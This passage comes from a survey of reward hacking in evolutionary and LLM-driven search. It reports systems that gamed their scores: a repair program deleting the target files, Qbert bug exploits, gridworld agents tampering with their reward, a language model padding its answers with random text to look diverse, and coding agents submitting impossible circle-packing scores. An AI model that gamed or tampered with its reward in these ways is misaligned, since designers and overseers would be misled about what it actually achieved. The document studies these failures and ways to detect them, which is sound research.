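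Sims instead changed the test so that creatures settled before the program measured their speed. In most of these cases the researchers repaired the score or the simulator and left the search alone. This suggests that the score was at fault. It doesn't prove it, because a new score can also remove a local peak where the search was stuck. One repair may not be enough. In the carbon project, the physicists patched their energy model, but the search then found low-energy results that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

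GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution, scored each candidate by comparing its output with target files. One candidate exploited this test by deleting the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers at once, even though the peers had not descended from it.

A stronger search can also find an exploit that a weaker one misses. A non-evolutionary method had identified two families of lens designs as probably optimal. An evolved design outperformed them by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the formal specification did not rule out.

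A suspiciously good score sometimes comes from a legitimate solution. In one experiment, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps. In another experiment, Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. The researchers tested the solution on every possible input, and it was correct each time.

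Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases don't show how often evolutionary searches exploit their scores. Researchers are also more likely to remember a 20-metre lens than a population that stopped improving.

### Two exploits in Qbert

The Qbert bug appeared after the network completed the first level and began jumping between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms blinked, the game did not move on to the next level, and the network gained close to a million points before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's original developers did not know about the bug.

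The network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluation games. A network that triggered it every time would average nearly four times as many points, so the search had not fully optimised even this exploit. A perfect optimiser would exploit the bug more reliably or find something that scored even higher.

The evolution strategy also found a lower-scoring trick. When an enemy is close, the player jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. The network repeats this indefinitely instead of completing the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points to gain another, but Lehman and colleagues say that, because of a known bug, the game doesn't count the player's death as a lost life.

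On either account, the run stopped at an exploit that scored lower than another available one. More exploration could have replaced the jumping trick with the blinking-platform trick, but that would not help a designer who wants the network to complete levels. If the designer wants only the highest score, neither trick is reward hacking.

### Errors that selection picks out

A score can also mislead without containing a loophole. Suppose that each candidate's proxy reward is its true value plus random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the proxy reward is then 2. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate scores about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. Its expected true value is

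proxy reward × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise),

which is half of 3.5, or about 1.8. The noise averages zero over all 100 candidates, but choosing the top scorer favours a candidate that was lucky as well as good. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem in decision analysis, where people rank their options by uncertain estimates of value.

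The winner's true value is still far above the average of 0. With this kind of noise, drawing more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the true value keeps rising. Adding a few large errors changes the result. In the last column below, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of 0.

| Candidates drawn | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's true value, noise only | Winner's true value, with rare exploits |
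|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

As in best-of-n selection, true value falls here without any breeding or convergence, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exploit.

### Lucky elites

If scores are noisy, elitism can preserve a candidate that scored well by luck. Suppose a candidate with a true value of 10 scores 13, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the program stores that score, a child with a true value of 11 has only about a 2% chance of beating it. If the program scores the parent again for each comparison, the child wins about 76% of the time. Storing the score can therefore keep the search stuck on a worse candidate.

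*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that re-scoring can smooth out noise but requires more evaluations. *Half a billion simulations* (2015), which used evolution to calibrate a geographical model, ran the model 100 times for each set of parameters. Some sets could still score well by chance, so the search also used 1% of its evaluations to re-score sets it had already tried.

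However, re-scoring can make matters worse. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied an elitist algorithm with one parent and one child. The score is the number of 1s before the first 0. With probability q, noise flips one random bit before the program calculates the score, without changing the stored string. If the algorithm never re-scores the parent and mutation flips one bit, the expected time to find the optimum is at most

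(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

iterations for n bits. Even if noise affects half of all evaluations, this bound is only about six times the bound without noise. With re-scoring, the time grows faster than any polynomial in n once the noise rate is well above order (log n)/n².

When the parent is re-scored in every iteration, noise can make a good parent look bad each time, and a much worse child may then replace it. A stored score that is too high does less damage here. The parent has only one 0 among the bits that the noisy score counted as 1s, so flipping that bit produces a child whose true score is as high as the stored one.

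This recovery works because a nearby string can legitimately match the inflated score. If a bug gives a candidate a score that no candidate can reach without the bug, waiting for a better child won't help. Re-scoring won't help either if the bug produces the same wrong score every time.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck accumulates when a search reuses the same test questions. In their main experiment, a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best version if it answered more questions correctly than the current one. When the search used 16 questions, the score after 20 generations was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

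The selection errors mostly made progress look larger than it was, which by itself is not reward hacking. Performance did not usually fall. On a question-classification task, the smaller of the two models tested still gained about 14 points with 16 questions, compared with 24 with 256. On a banking task, its measured score rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on the separate questions barely changed.

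Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the search never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Re-scoring on the original 16 questions would not have removed the bias, because those questions would tend to favour the same instructions again.

### False optima in a score model

A model that approximates the real score can repeat the same errors at every evaluation. It learns from limited examples, and its predictions are less reliable where examples are sparse. Some candidates there will be scored too high, and a search that maximises the predicted score will move towards them. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested an evolution strategy with an approximate score and found that it converged incorrectly if the approximation had false optima. They proposed using the real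 score for some candidates or for some whole generations.

Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing, even though the model predicts the best possible outcome. The model's large error falls in a sparsely sampled region, so it hardly changes average accuracy, but optimisation selects a treatment from that region.

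In 2019 Philipp Renz and colleagues tested for this problem in molecule design, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the experiment. It used data on whether molecules act on three biological targets. For each target, the researchers split the data in half and trained three models:

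- An optimisation model, trained on the first half, guided the search.
- A model control used the same half but a different random seed.
- A data control used the second half.

If a molecule has features that make it active, the control models should tend to agree with the optimisation model. Instead, the optimisation score rose during the search while the control scores levelled off at much lower values, and sometimes fell. This happened with a genetic algorithm, a neural network that learned from its best molecules, and a particle swarm, in which many searchers share information, so the failure was not specific to genetic algorithms. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the original study, adds that many high-scoring molecules had features that chemists would reject, such as nitrogen-fluorine bonds.

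Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the optimisation model. Langevin and colleagues attributed most of the gap to disagreement between the models before any search began. For one target, EGFR, they examined molecules that none of the models had trained on. Those with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. A search could therefore produce a large gap by finding more molecules like these. The three datasets were small, with between 40 and 140 active molecules each.

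Langevin and colleagues then set up two tasks in which the models agreed better from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. They also started the searches from molecules similar to the training data, so better models may not account for the whole improvement. They say their results don't rule out exploitation of the models, and some of the new molecules were still useless for drug discovery despite high control scores.

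They attribute the failure to the score rather than the search, but selection still matters, because picking the top molecules from an ordinary list was enough to expose the models' disagreement. The control scores are also predictions rather than laboratory measurements, so a low one doesn't prove that a molecule is inactive. Renz and colleagues recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising, which requires setting aside data that could otherwise improve the optimisation model.

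### Why true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it, even without noise or local peaks. Like Skalse and colleagues, they use the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible sets of these frequencies form a convex shape with flat sides.

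Suppose the proxy and true rewards point in directions less than 90 degrees apart. From a point inside the shape, moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises true return. The path eventually reaches a side and has to turn. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower true return.

In a simplified example, x is how thoroughly a robot cleans a room and y is how much air freshener it sprays, each from 0 to 1. The proxy measures how fresh the room smells, as 2x + y. The owner dislikes air freshener, so the true value is 2x − y.

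| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase cleaning (x) twice as fast as air freshener (y), which also raises the true value. Once cleaning can't improve, only more air freshener raises the proxy, so a perfect optimiser of the proxy would spray as much as possible, and the true value would fall. The final policy is still better than the starting one, so this drop is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the starting policy is the base policy.

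Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in many small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. As they gradually optimised the policy more strongly for the proxy, true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Premature convergence cannot explain these drops, because a linear function on a convex shape has no local peaks lower than its global maximum. The figure applies to their choice of environments and randomly generated rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often practical systems fail.

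The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Optimisation should stop when the gain in proxy return, divided by the distance the policy's frequencies move, falls below

sin θ × the length of the proxy reward vector,

where the length counts only the directions in which the frequencies can change. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the length is about 2.24, so the threshold is about 1.8. The first stage gains 2.24 per unit of distance, but spraying more air freshener gains only 1. The rule therefore stops at the second row of the table, before the true value falls.

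The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle limit could start to fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. If the robot's owner liked air freshener, so that the true value was 2x + 2y, the rule with the same limit of 53 degrees would still stop at a true value of 3 when 4 was available.

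If the designer's limit is too small, the policy may lose as much true return as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. A genetic algorithm that converges early may also stop before the true value falls, but only by luck, because nothing makes it lose diversity before the proxy becomes misleading.

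## Does keeping a population diverse prevent reward hacking?

Fitness sharing and island models keep a population varied so that the search can find a higher score. If an exploit has the highest score, variety could instead help by keeping candidates that do the intended task in the population after the exploit has outscored them. Someone must still pick one of those candidates over the exploit, and whether any remain depends on the kind of variety the search preserves.

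### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the score and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, start with a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where it finished. The program runs each candidate, finds the k earlier or current candidates with the most similar descriptions, and averages the distances to them:

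novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

The most novel candidates become parents. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters a permanent archive, which later candidates have to differ from. Without the archive, the population could return to behaviours it had already tried.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the structure and the connection weights of a neural network. The networks steered a simulated robot through two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs, selecting at random solved it in 4, and selecting for novelty solved it in 39. As in the earlier maze experiment, the runs that selected for closeness had converged prematurely, and here selecting for novelty fixed the problem.

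The behaviour description contributed a lot to this result. The task was to reach a place, and the description recorded only where each robot finished, so reaching that place counted as a new behaviour. All routes to the same spot counted as one behaviour, which left far fewer behaviours to explore.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search struggles when there are too many possible behaviours and most of them are useless. Quality-diversity search therefore reintroduces the score, but only to compare candidates that behave alike. An early version, novelty search with local competition, rates each candidate on its novelty and on how its score compares with those of its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). A slow, stable walking robot is then rated against other slow walkers, not against a fast runner.

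Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, replaces neighbours with a fixed grid. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into intervals. The program then works as follows:

1. Generate random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the highest-scoring candidate in each cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and alter a copy of its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
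3. Run the new candidate to find its score and features.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or the current occupant scores lower, then return to step 2.

Elitism applies separately within each cell, and a high score does not make a candidate more likely to be chosen as a parent. Exact copies of a candidate all land in the same cell, so they cannot fill the population.

In the two-peak example, suppose the grid has 21 cells, one for each possible number of 1s in a string. The exploit, which is all 0s, can occupy only the first cell. The number of 1s in an honest string ranges from 10 to 20, so honest strings can occupy 11 cells however high the exploit scores.

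Now suppose the exploit needs only its first ten bits to be 0, and the grid counts 1s among the last ten. Honest strings and exploits can each reach all 11 cells, and the exploits win every cell by 12 points to 10. MAP-Elites can confine an exploit that works with only a narrow range of behaviours, but one that works with many different behaviours can take over the grid.

MAP-Elites can also make an exploit easier to find. Mouret and Clune found that its best candidates scored higher than those of a traditional evolutionary algorithm on a pattern-recognition task, though they call their data preliminary. Feiden and Garcke also found it well suited to problems whose rewards lead the search away from the best solution (*Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, 2023). By the perfect-optimiser test, finding higher-scoring candidates is an advantage only when the best-scoring one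 does the intended task.

### Two worlds with a hidden safety score

Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, tested these methods directly on reward hacking. The experiment used two gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time for 100 steps. In both, the agent can tamper with its reward by altering the reward calculation or the observations that feed it. The algorithms received only the reward, while a hidden safety score measured how well the agent did the intended task.

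In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. At each step, it gains a point if the diamond is in the area and loses a point for each of three rocks there. One switch reverses the sign of the diamond's points, and another reverses the sign of the rocks' points. An agent that visits the rock switch and then pushes everything into the goal area gains 4 points per step, while its safety score falls by 2 per step. The highest possible reward over an episode is 300, and the highest safety score is 93.

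In the tomato world, the agent should water dry plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward depends on how many plants appear watered. Standing on one particular square makes all of them appear watered. An agent that goes straight there and stays earns about 54 points, while agents trained on the true objective generally earn about 15.

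Nilsen compared NEAT, driven by reward alone, with novelty search, local competition and MAP-Elites. All four evolved neural networks using the same mutation and crossover operators, with ten runs each and a million evaluations per run. The three behaviour-based methods ran with two kinds of description:

| | Task-specific description | Generic description |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks and diamonds | Final positions of the diamond and the rocks | The agent's 100 actions in order |
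| Tomatoes | Number of plants watered and number of squares visited | The agent's 100 actions in order |

MAP-Elites could not use the full list of actions, because even two intervals per action would give a grid of 2^100 cells, or about 10^30. Its generic description instead counted how often the agent moved in each of the four directions.

### What each method kept

The next table compares the final populations.

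| Method | Description | Rocks and diamonds | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | None | No safe candidates | No safe candidates |
| Novelty search | Task-specific | Intended solution, though some runs lost it for a time | Some honest attempts |
| Local competition | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Honest attempts, not reliably good |
| MAP-Elites | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Honest attempts, not reliably good |
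| Novelty search | Generic | No safe candidates | No good honest candidates |
| Local competition | Generic | Intended solution in many runs | Every candidate tampered |
| MAP-Elites | Generic | Intended solution in most runs | No good honest candidates |

NEAT's best candidates in the rocks world gathered around the highest reward, so its failure there was not premature convergence. Only tampering can reach that reward, which means a perfect optimiser would have returned an exploit too. The best safety score in NEAT's population started at a reasonable level and fell to 0 as networks with higher reward replaced safer ones.

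NEAT preserves genetic diversity. It groups networks into species according to how many genes they have in common and how much their weights differ, then makes members of a species share fitness. In this experiment, it also kept the five best networks of each species. But very different networks can produce the same behaviour, and the best networks in every species ended up tampering.

The comparison between NEAT and MAP-Elites somewhat favors MAP-Elites. NEAT held 200 networks, while MAP-Elites had room for 10,000 in the rocks world. Nilsen also compared only final populations, so safe networks that NEAT had found and discarded did not count. Storing more candidates might explain part of MAP-Elites' advantage. It is less likely to explain the results of local competition, which kept honest candidates in the tomato world with one description and lost them all with the other.

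Quality-diversity search did not stop agents from tampering. With task-specific descriptions in the rocks world, the largest groups in the final populations had high rewards and low safety scores. Average safety fell throughout the runs, even though every run still contained the intended solution.

### Why the description mattered

The reward formula suggests that the task-specific description worked in the rocks world because it separates agents that finish with only the diamond in the goal area from agents that finish with everything there. An agent in the first group gains nothing by reversing the sign for rocks while no rocks are in the goal area, and reversing the sign for the diamond makes its reward negative. Within this group, the proxy reward therefore mostly matches the true objective, so an honest agent can win its cell. The two can still differ because the description ignores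 what happened before the final step.

The tomato description separates honest agents from tampering ones less well. An agent can water a few plants and then stand on the tampering square, which earns more than watering the same number without tampering. Honest agents are more likely to win cells that require so much watering that little time is left to tamper.

This description also depends on knowing how many plants the agent really watered, which is close to the true objective. Nilsen concedes that the description may be unrealistically task-specific. A designer who could measure that number could reward it directly and remove much of the incentive to tamper.

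The generic description requires no such knowledge, but it can count trivial differences as variety. For example, an agent in a corner stays put whichever of the two walls it walks into. With 90 steps left, it can do this in 2^90 (about 10^27) ways, each a different list of actions, even though the agent only stands in the corner. Local competition in the tomato world similarly found many routes to the tampering square.

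Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*. When a description has many dimensions, many of the solutions a search finds can have similar descriptions, which makes it hard to guide the search towards new behaviour. *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* (2025) uses MAP-Elites with a different generic description, based on how often a policy visits each state. In the tomato world, such a description would separate an agent that stands still from one that walks among the plants, regardless of the order of their actions.

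Generic descriptions did better in the rocks world, where Nilsen found no significant difference between the best safety scores with generic and task-specific descriptions for either quality-diversity method. Ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real difference, though. Safe candidates were also disappearing as the generic runs went on, so a longer search might have kept fewer of them.

The worlds may differ partly because tampering is easier in some than in others. In the tomato world, every method except novelty search found the maximum reward within 100 evaluations. NEAT's first generation had 200 random networks, so one of them must have found the exploit before any selection took place. Safety scores soon stopped improving. Nilsen suggests that the easy exploit removed the need to evolve the more complex skill of tending plants, or the steps towards it.

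In the rocks world, tampering for a high reward takes more skill than the intended task, so agents could evolve to push the diamond before they evolved to exploit the switches. The two worlds also differ in their randomness and behaviour descriptions, so an experiment that changed only the difficulty of tampering would test this explanation better.

### Choosing the honest candidate

Selecting the highest scorer from these quality-diversity populations would produce an exploit. In a 2023 follow-up, researchers took the populations evolved with task-specific descriptions, ranked the candidates by reward, and checked them from the top, discarding any that exploited the reward. In every population, they found a safe candidate that performed well within what they considered a reasonable number of checks.

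However, the researchers used the hidden safety score to decide which candidates were safe, passing a candidate if its safety score equalled its reward in three evaluations. In practice, an inspector would have to recognise cheating without this score. The demonstration also depends on someone having already discovered the cheat. An exploit that the inspector failed to recognise would probably be near the top of the list and so among the first to pass.

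Starting from the top can also take a long time. If a population of 10,000 contains 500 honest candidates and 3,000 exploits that score higher than any of them, the inspector would reach the first honest candidate on check 3,001. Checking in random order would take about 20 checks on average, but the honest candidate it found would usually be worse.

A limit on honest reward can sometimes shorten the list. In the rocks world, an honest agent gains at most 1 point per step, so any reward above 100 must involve tampering. This does not work in the tomato world. The exploit there earns exactly what an honest agent would earn if it could keep every plant watered at every step, so its reward is not obviously impossible.

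Another option is to rerun the search with known cheats excluded, but this may take too long for a difficult problem and may lead to a different cheat. Game testers can benefit from this repetition. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study of the ice hockey game NHL26, masks the reward for behaviours that earlier agents found, which pushes later agents towards different ones. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses quality-diversity search to look for varied faults in trained policies. A designer could use either approach to collect several exploits and then repair the score, without relying on the search to produce a candidate that doesn't cheat.

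### Exploiting the measure of diversity

Nilsen warns that an agent able to alter its reward function might also alter the function that describes its behaviour. It could then tamper in the most rewarding way while the altered description made its behaviour look novel. Nilsen calls this "behaviour tampering" but did not test whether it happens.

Language models trained to give varied answers have done something similar without altering any code. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the reward for quality depended only on the final answer, and a second reward encouraged diversity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that the model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which made its responses look diverse. Multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question failed because the model added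 text superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when another model judged the quality of the whole response.

Several projects restrict what can earn a diversity reward:

- *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the reward and gives it only for correct answers, since being different is easier than solving a hard problem.
- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) requires a minimum quality for each prompt and adds penalties for known tricks.
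- *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) checks that a response uses the strategy it names, so that a model cannot earn the reward just by changing the label.

Requiring correct answers works well when a program can check them. If the quality measure scores an exploit too highly, the exploit meets the requirement and can also receive the diversity reward.

Allowing a search to vary its candidates more freely can also create more ways to exploit the reward. In program search, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that letting language models rewrite whole files, rather than make small edits, increased structural diversity but also made reward hacking more frequent and subtler.

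### Diverse language models

No one seems to have replicated the gridworld experiment directly, although later work has applied diverse search to much larger models. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained varied policies on tasks with image inputs. The policies matched the quality of those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but this comparison does not test whether any of the varied policies avoided an exploit.

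In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolved adapters for a 7-billion-parameter language model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The search ran for 50 generations with a population of 32 adapters and scored each adapter for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It also stored adapters in a grid of 1,000 cells, made by dividing each of the three scores into ten intervals.

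Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with ORPO, a training method that adjusts a single model by following gradients. They measured coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups that the models handled with more than 60% accuracy. Over 30 runs, median coverage was 82.5% for EvoPref and 70.0% for ORPO. The proportion of prompts that produced nearly identical responses was 11.0% for EvoPref and 20.6% for ORPO. Removing the grid lowered EvoPref's coverage to 71.2%, and removing its rule that favours adapters in less crowded regions lowered it to 70.0%, so both parts were important for diversity.

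However, the grid separates adapters by their scores, not by a description of what they do. Suppose one adapter refuses dangerous requests and another gives dangerous answers that the harmlessness test fails to detect. If they have the same three scores, they belong in the same cell, which holds only one adapter. If the second scores higher on harmlessness, it can occupy its own cell, but nothing marks that cell as containing an exploit.

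The safety results can't rule this out either. EvoPref's median safety score was 91.2%, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, and an adapter chosen for safety reached 93.8%. But the same classifier, Llama Guard, provided both the harmlessness score during the search and the safety score afterwards. An adapter that exploited the classifier's errors could score well on both. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their automated measures are imperfect and say practitioners need to inspect the stored adapters before deployment.

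## What happens when a language model writes the mutations?

In an AlphaEvolve-style search, the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the mutations. The model can work out what a program does and rewrite a whole part of it, so its changes are far from random. It may keep returning to the same few designs even when selection doesn't favour them. It may also write an exploit in one step if it can guess how the evaluator calculates the score. In the two-peak example, by contrast, random mutation would need at least ten simultaneous flips to turn an honest string into the exploit.

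### The loop

A user starts AlphaEvolve with a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores any program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes the loop that systems of this kind share:

1. Choose one or more parent programs from a database, based on their scores.
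2. Build a prompt from the parent's code, the problem description and instructions for improving the program.
3. Ask the model for an edit and apply it to the parent.
4. Run the new program and calculate its score.
5. Store the program and its score in the database.

A run repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. The prompt can also contain programs other than the parent. In the paper's runs with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, the prompt included the three top-scoring programs and two others for variety. A high-scoring exploit could therefore influence new programs even when their parent contained no exploit.

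AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program in each cell of a grid. OpenEvolve does the same. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the axes of OpenEvolve's grid as the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. Both axes measure how a program is written rather than what it does, so programs that use the same exploit could occupy many cells.

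### Convergence without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a language model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They removed selection by accepting every valid program, whatever it did. The programs used a small language for steering an agent around a grid. To compare their structures, the researchers ignored details such as which way the agent turned and kept only the arrangement of conditions, loops and actions.

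The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93% of its mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about ten structures. A classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 from the same starting programs.

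Neither selection nor genetic drift can explain this convergence, because each chain held only one program at a time. The cause must be how the model writes mutations. A chain of random bit flips would eventually spend equal time on every string, but some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The researchers repeated four of the 50 wordings 30 times each, all from the same starting program. The table gives the average number of different programs and structures per chain.

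| Mutation | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model, asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model, asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical operator | about 270 | about 143 |

Only a few of the 50 wordings kept the model exploring, and instructions with similar meanings could give very different results. The choice of model also mattered. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 produced six programs that all had the same structure, while one with GPT-5 Mini, set to reason before answering, produced 301 programs with 225 structures. The model comparison used only one chain per combination of model and wording.

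These chains had no score, so the experiment cannot show whether the model converged prematurely or whether its programs were better than the random ones. It also used a very restricted language and did not measure what the programs did. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might lead the model to write programs outside its usual structures, but they did not test this.

### Many programs, few ideas

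*An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for convergence in searches that do use scores. It distinguishes a candidate from its principle, the design idea it shares with similar candidates. For example, programs that split a calculation into parallel blocks share a principle even if their blocks differ in size.

They count principles in a way that allows for how common each one is. If p is a principle's share of the best candidates so far, the effective number of principles is

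exp(−sum of p ln p).

If 49 of 50 candidates share one principle and the last has another, the effective number is about 1.1, not 2. The researchers found strong evidence of harmful convergence when a run met three conditions:

- The effective number was low.
- The score had almost stopped improving with at least 30% of the budget left.
- The best result was still far below a known solution from elsewhere.

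The last condition excludes runs that converged on an excellent solution. In one control task, which was to write a simple piece of code for a graphics chip (GPU), 24 of the 25 runs ended with at most two effective principles, but all 25 beat an expert's program, so the convergence did no obvious harm.

Of 161 runs on molecule design, network analysis and GPU code, 55% met all three conditions, and another 23% gave weaker evidence of convergence. The convergence was easy to miss because the candidates kept changing. In molecule design, a principle is the core that similar molecules share. The average effective number of principles there fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6 with the four main models, but a standard measure of chemical variety stayed moderate.

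In the GPU runs, the search may have neglected good approaches because their first attempts were slow. When the first attempt at a new approach was faster than the current best program, the search usually wrote dozens more programs that used it. It wrote only a handful when the first attempt was slower. The expert's approach was almost always slower at first, much as partial versions of the best string score badly in a deceptive problem. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the slow first attempts caused the neglect.

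Adding variety helped only occasionally. Ran and colleagues tried more random sampling, web searches and pairs of models on molecule design, but 54% of 65 runs still met all three conditions. A hint partway through that named a better principle raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score from 3.998 to 4.699, the score of the best known molecule, but it did not raise the averages of GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5. Some models apparently could not turn the idea into good candidates.

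These runs combined selection with the model's tendencies, so they don't show how much each contributed. The history of earlier attempts in the prompt may also cause convergence. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran searches for an equation that fits data and found that a run without early success rarely recovered. Across ten runs of OpenEvolve, the worst final error was over 1,000 times the best. Yan, Peng and colleagues suspect that summaries of earlier attempts, most of them failures, lead the model to propose similar ideas. History cannot be the whole explanation, since the model in Gurkan and colleagues' runs converged even though the prompts contained only the current program.

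PACEvolve responds by deleting history. It measures each improvement as a share of the remaining distance to a target:

progress = (old error − new error) / (old error − target error).

With a target of 0, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as 20% progress, and so does reducing it from 0.05 to 0.04. When a running average of progress falls too low, the search may return to an earlier state and discard everything since, or borrow from another island. Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier systems. However, this rule depends only on the score, so a search that kept finding better exploits would appear to be making healthy progress.

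### Exploits in circle packing

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* measures exploits with a system called Vesper. Vesper gives each parent program to a coding agent instead of asking a model for a single edit. The agent can read files, run the evaluation and fix mistakes before submitting a new version. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634.

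A second agent inspected new programs and barred any it judged to be exploits from becoming parents. The researchers ran the search with and without this detection, and also varied whether the coding agents could consult a history of earlier attempts. In the table, the stronger model is GPT-5.2-Codex and the weaker is GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each row combines two runs and shows the average number of programs, the average share flagged, and the best valid score from either run.

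| Model | History | Detection | Programs | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | Yes | Off | 742 | not measured | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | Off | 452 | not measured | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | Yes | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| Weaker | Yes | Off | 90 | not measured | 2.63598 |
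| Weaker | No | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | No | Off | 110 | not measured | 2.63586 |

The detector always ran on the weaker model, so it may have missed exploits or flagged legitimate programs. But the difference between the models also appears in the runs without detection, where the stronger model's top raw scores exceeded 10^10, while the weaker model's were the plausible values shown in the table.

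A score of 10^10 is impossible because the circles' total area is at most 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. When detection was off, the researchers therefore discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best result. That rule would not catch a program that raised its score slightly by letting circles overlap.

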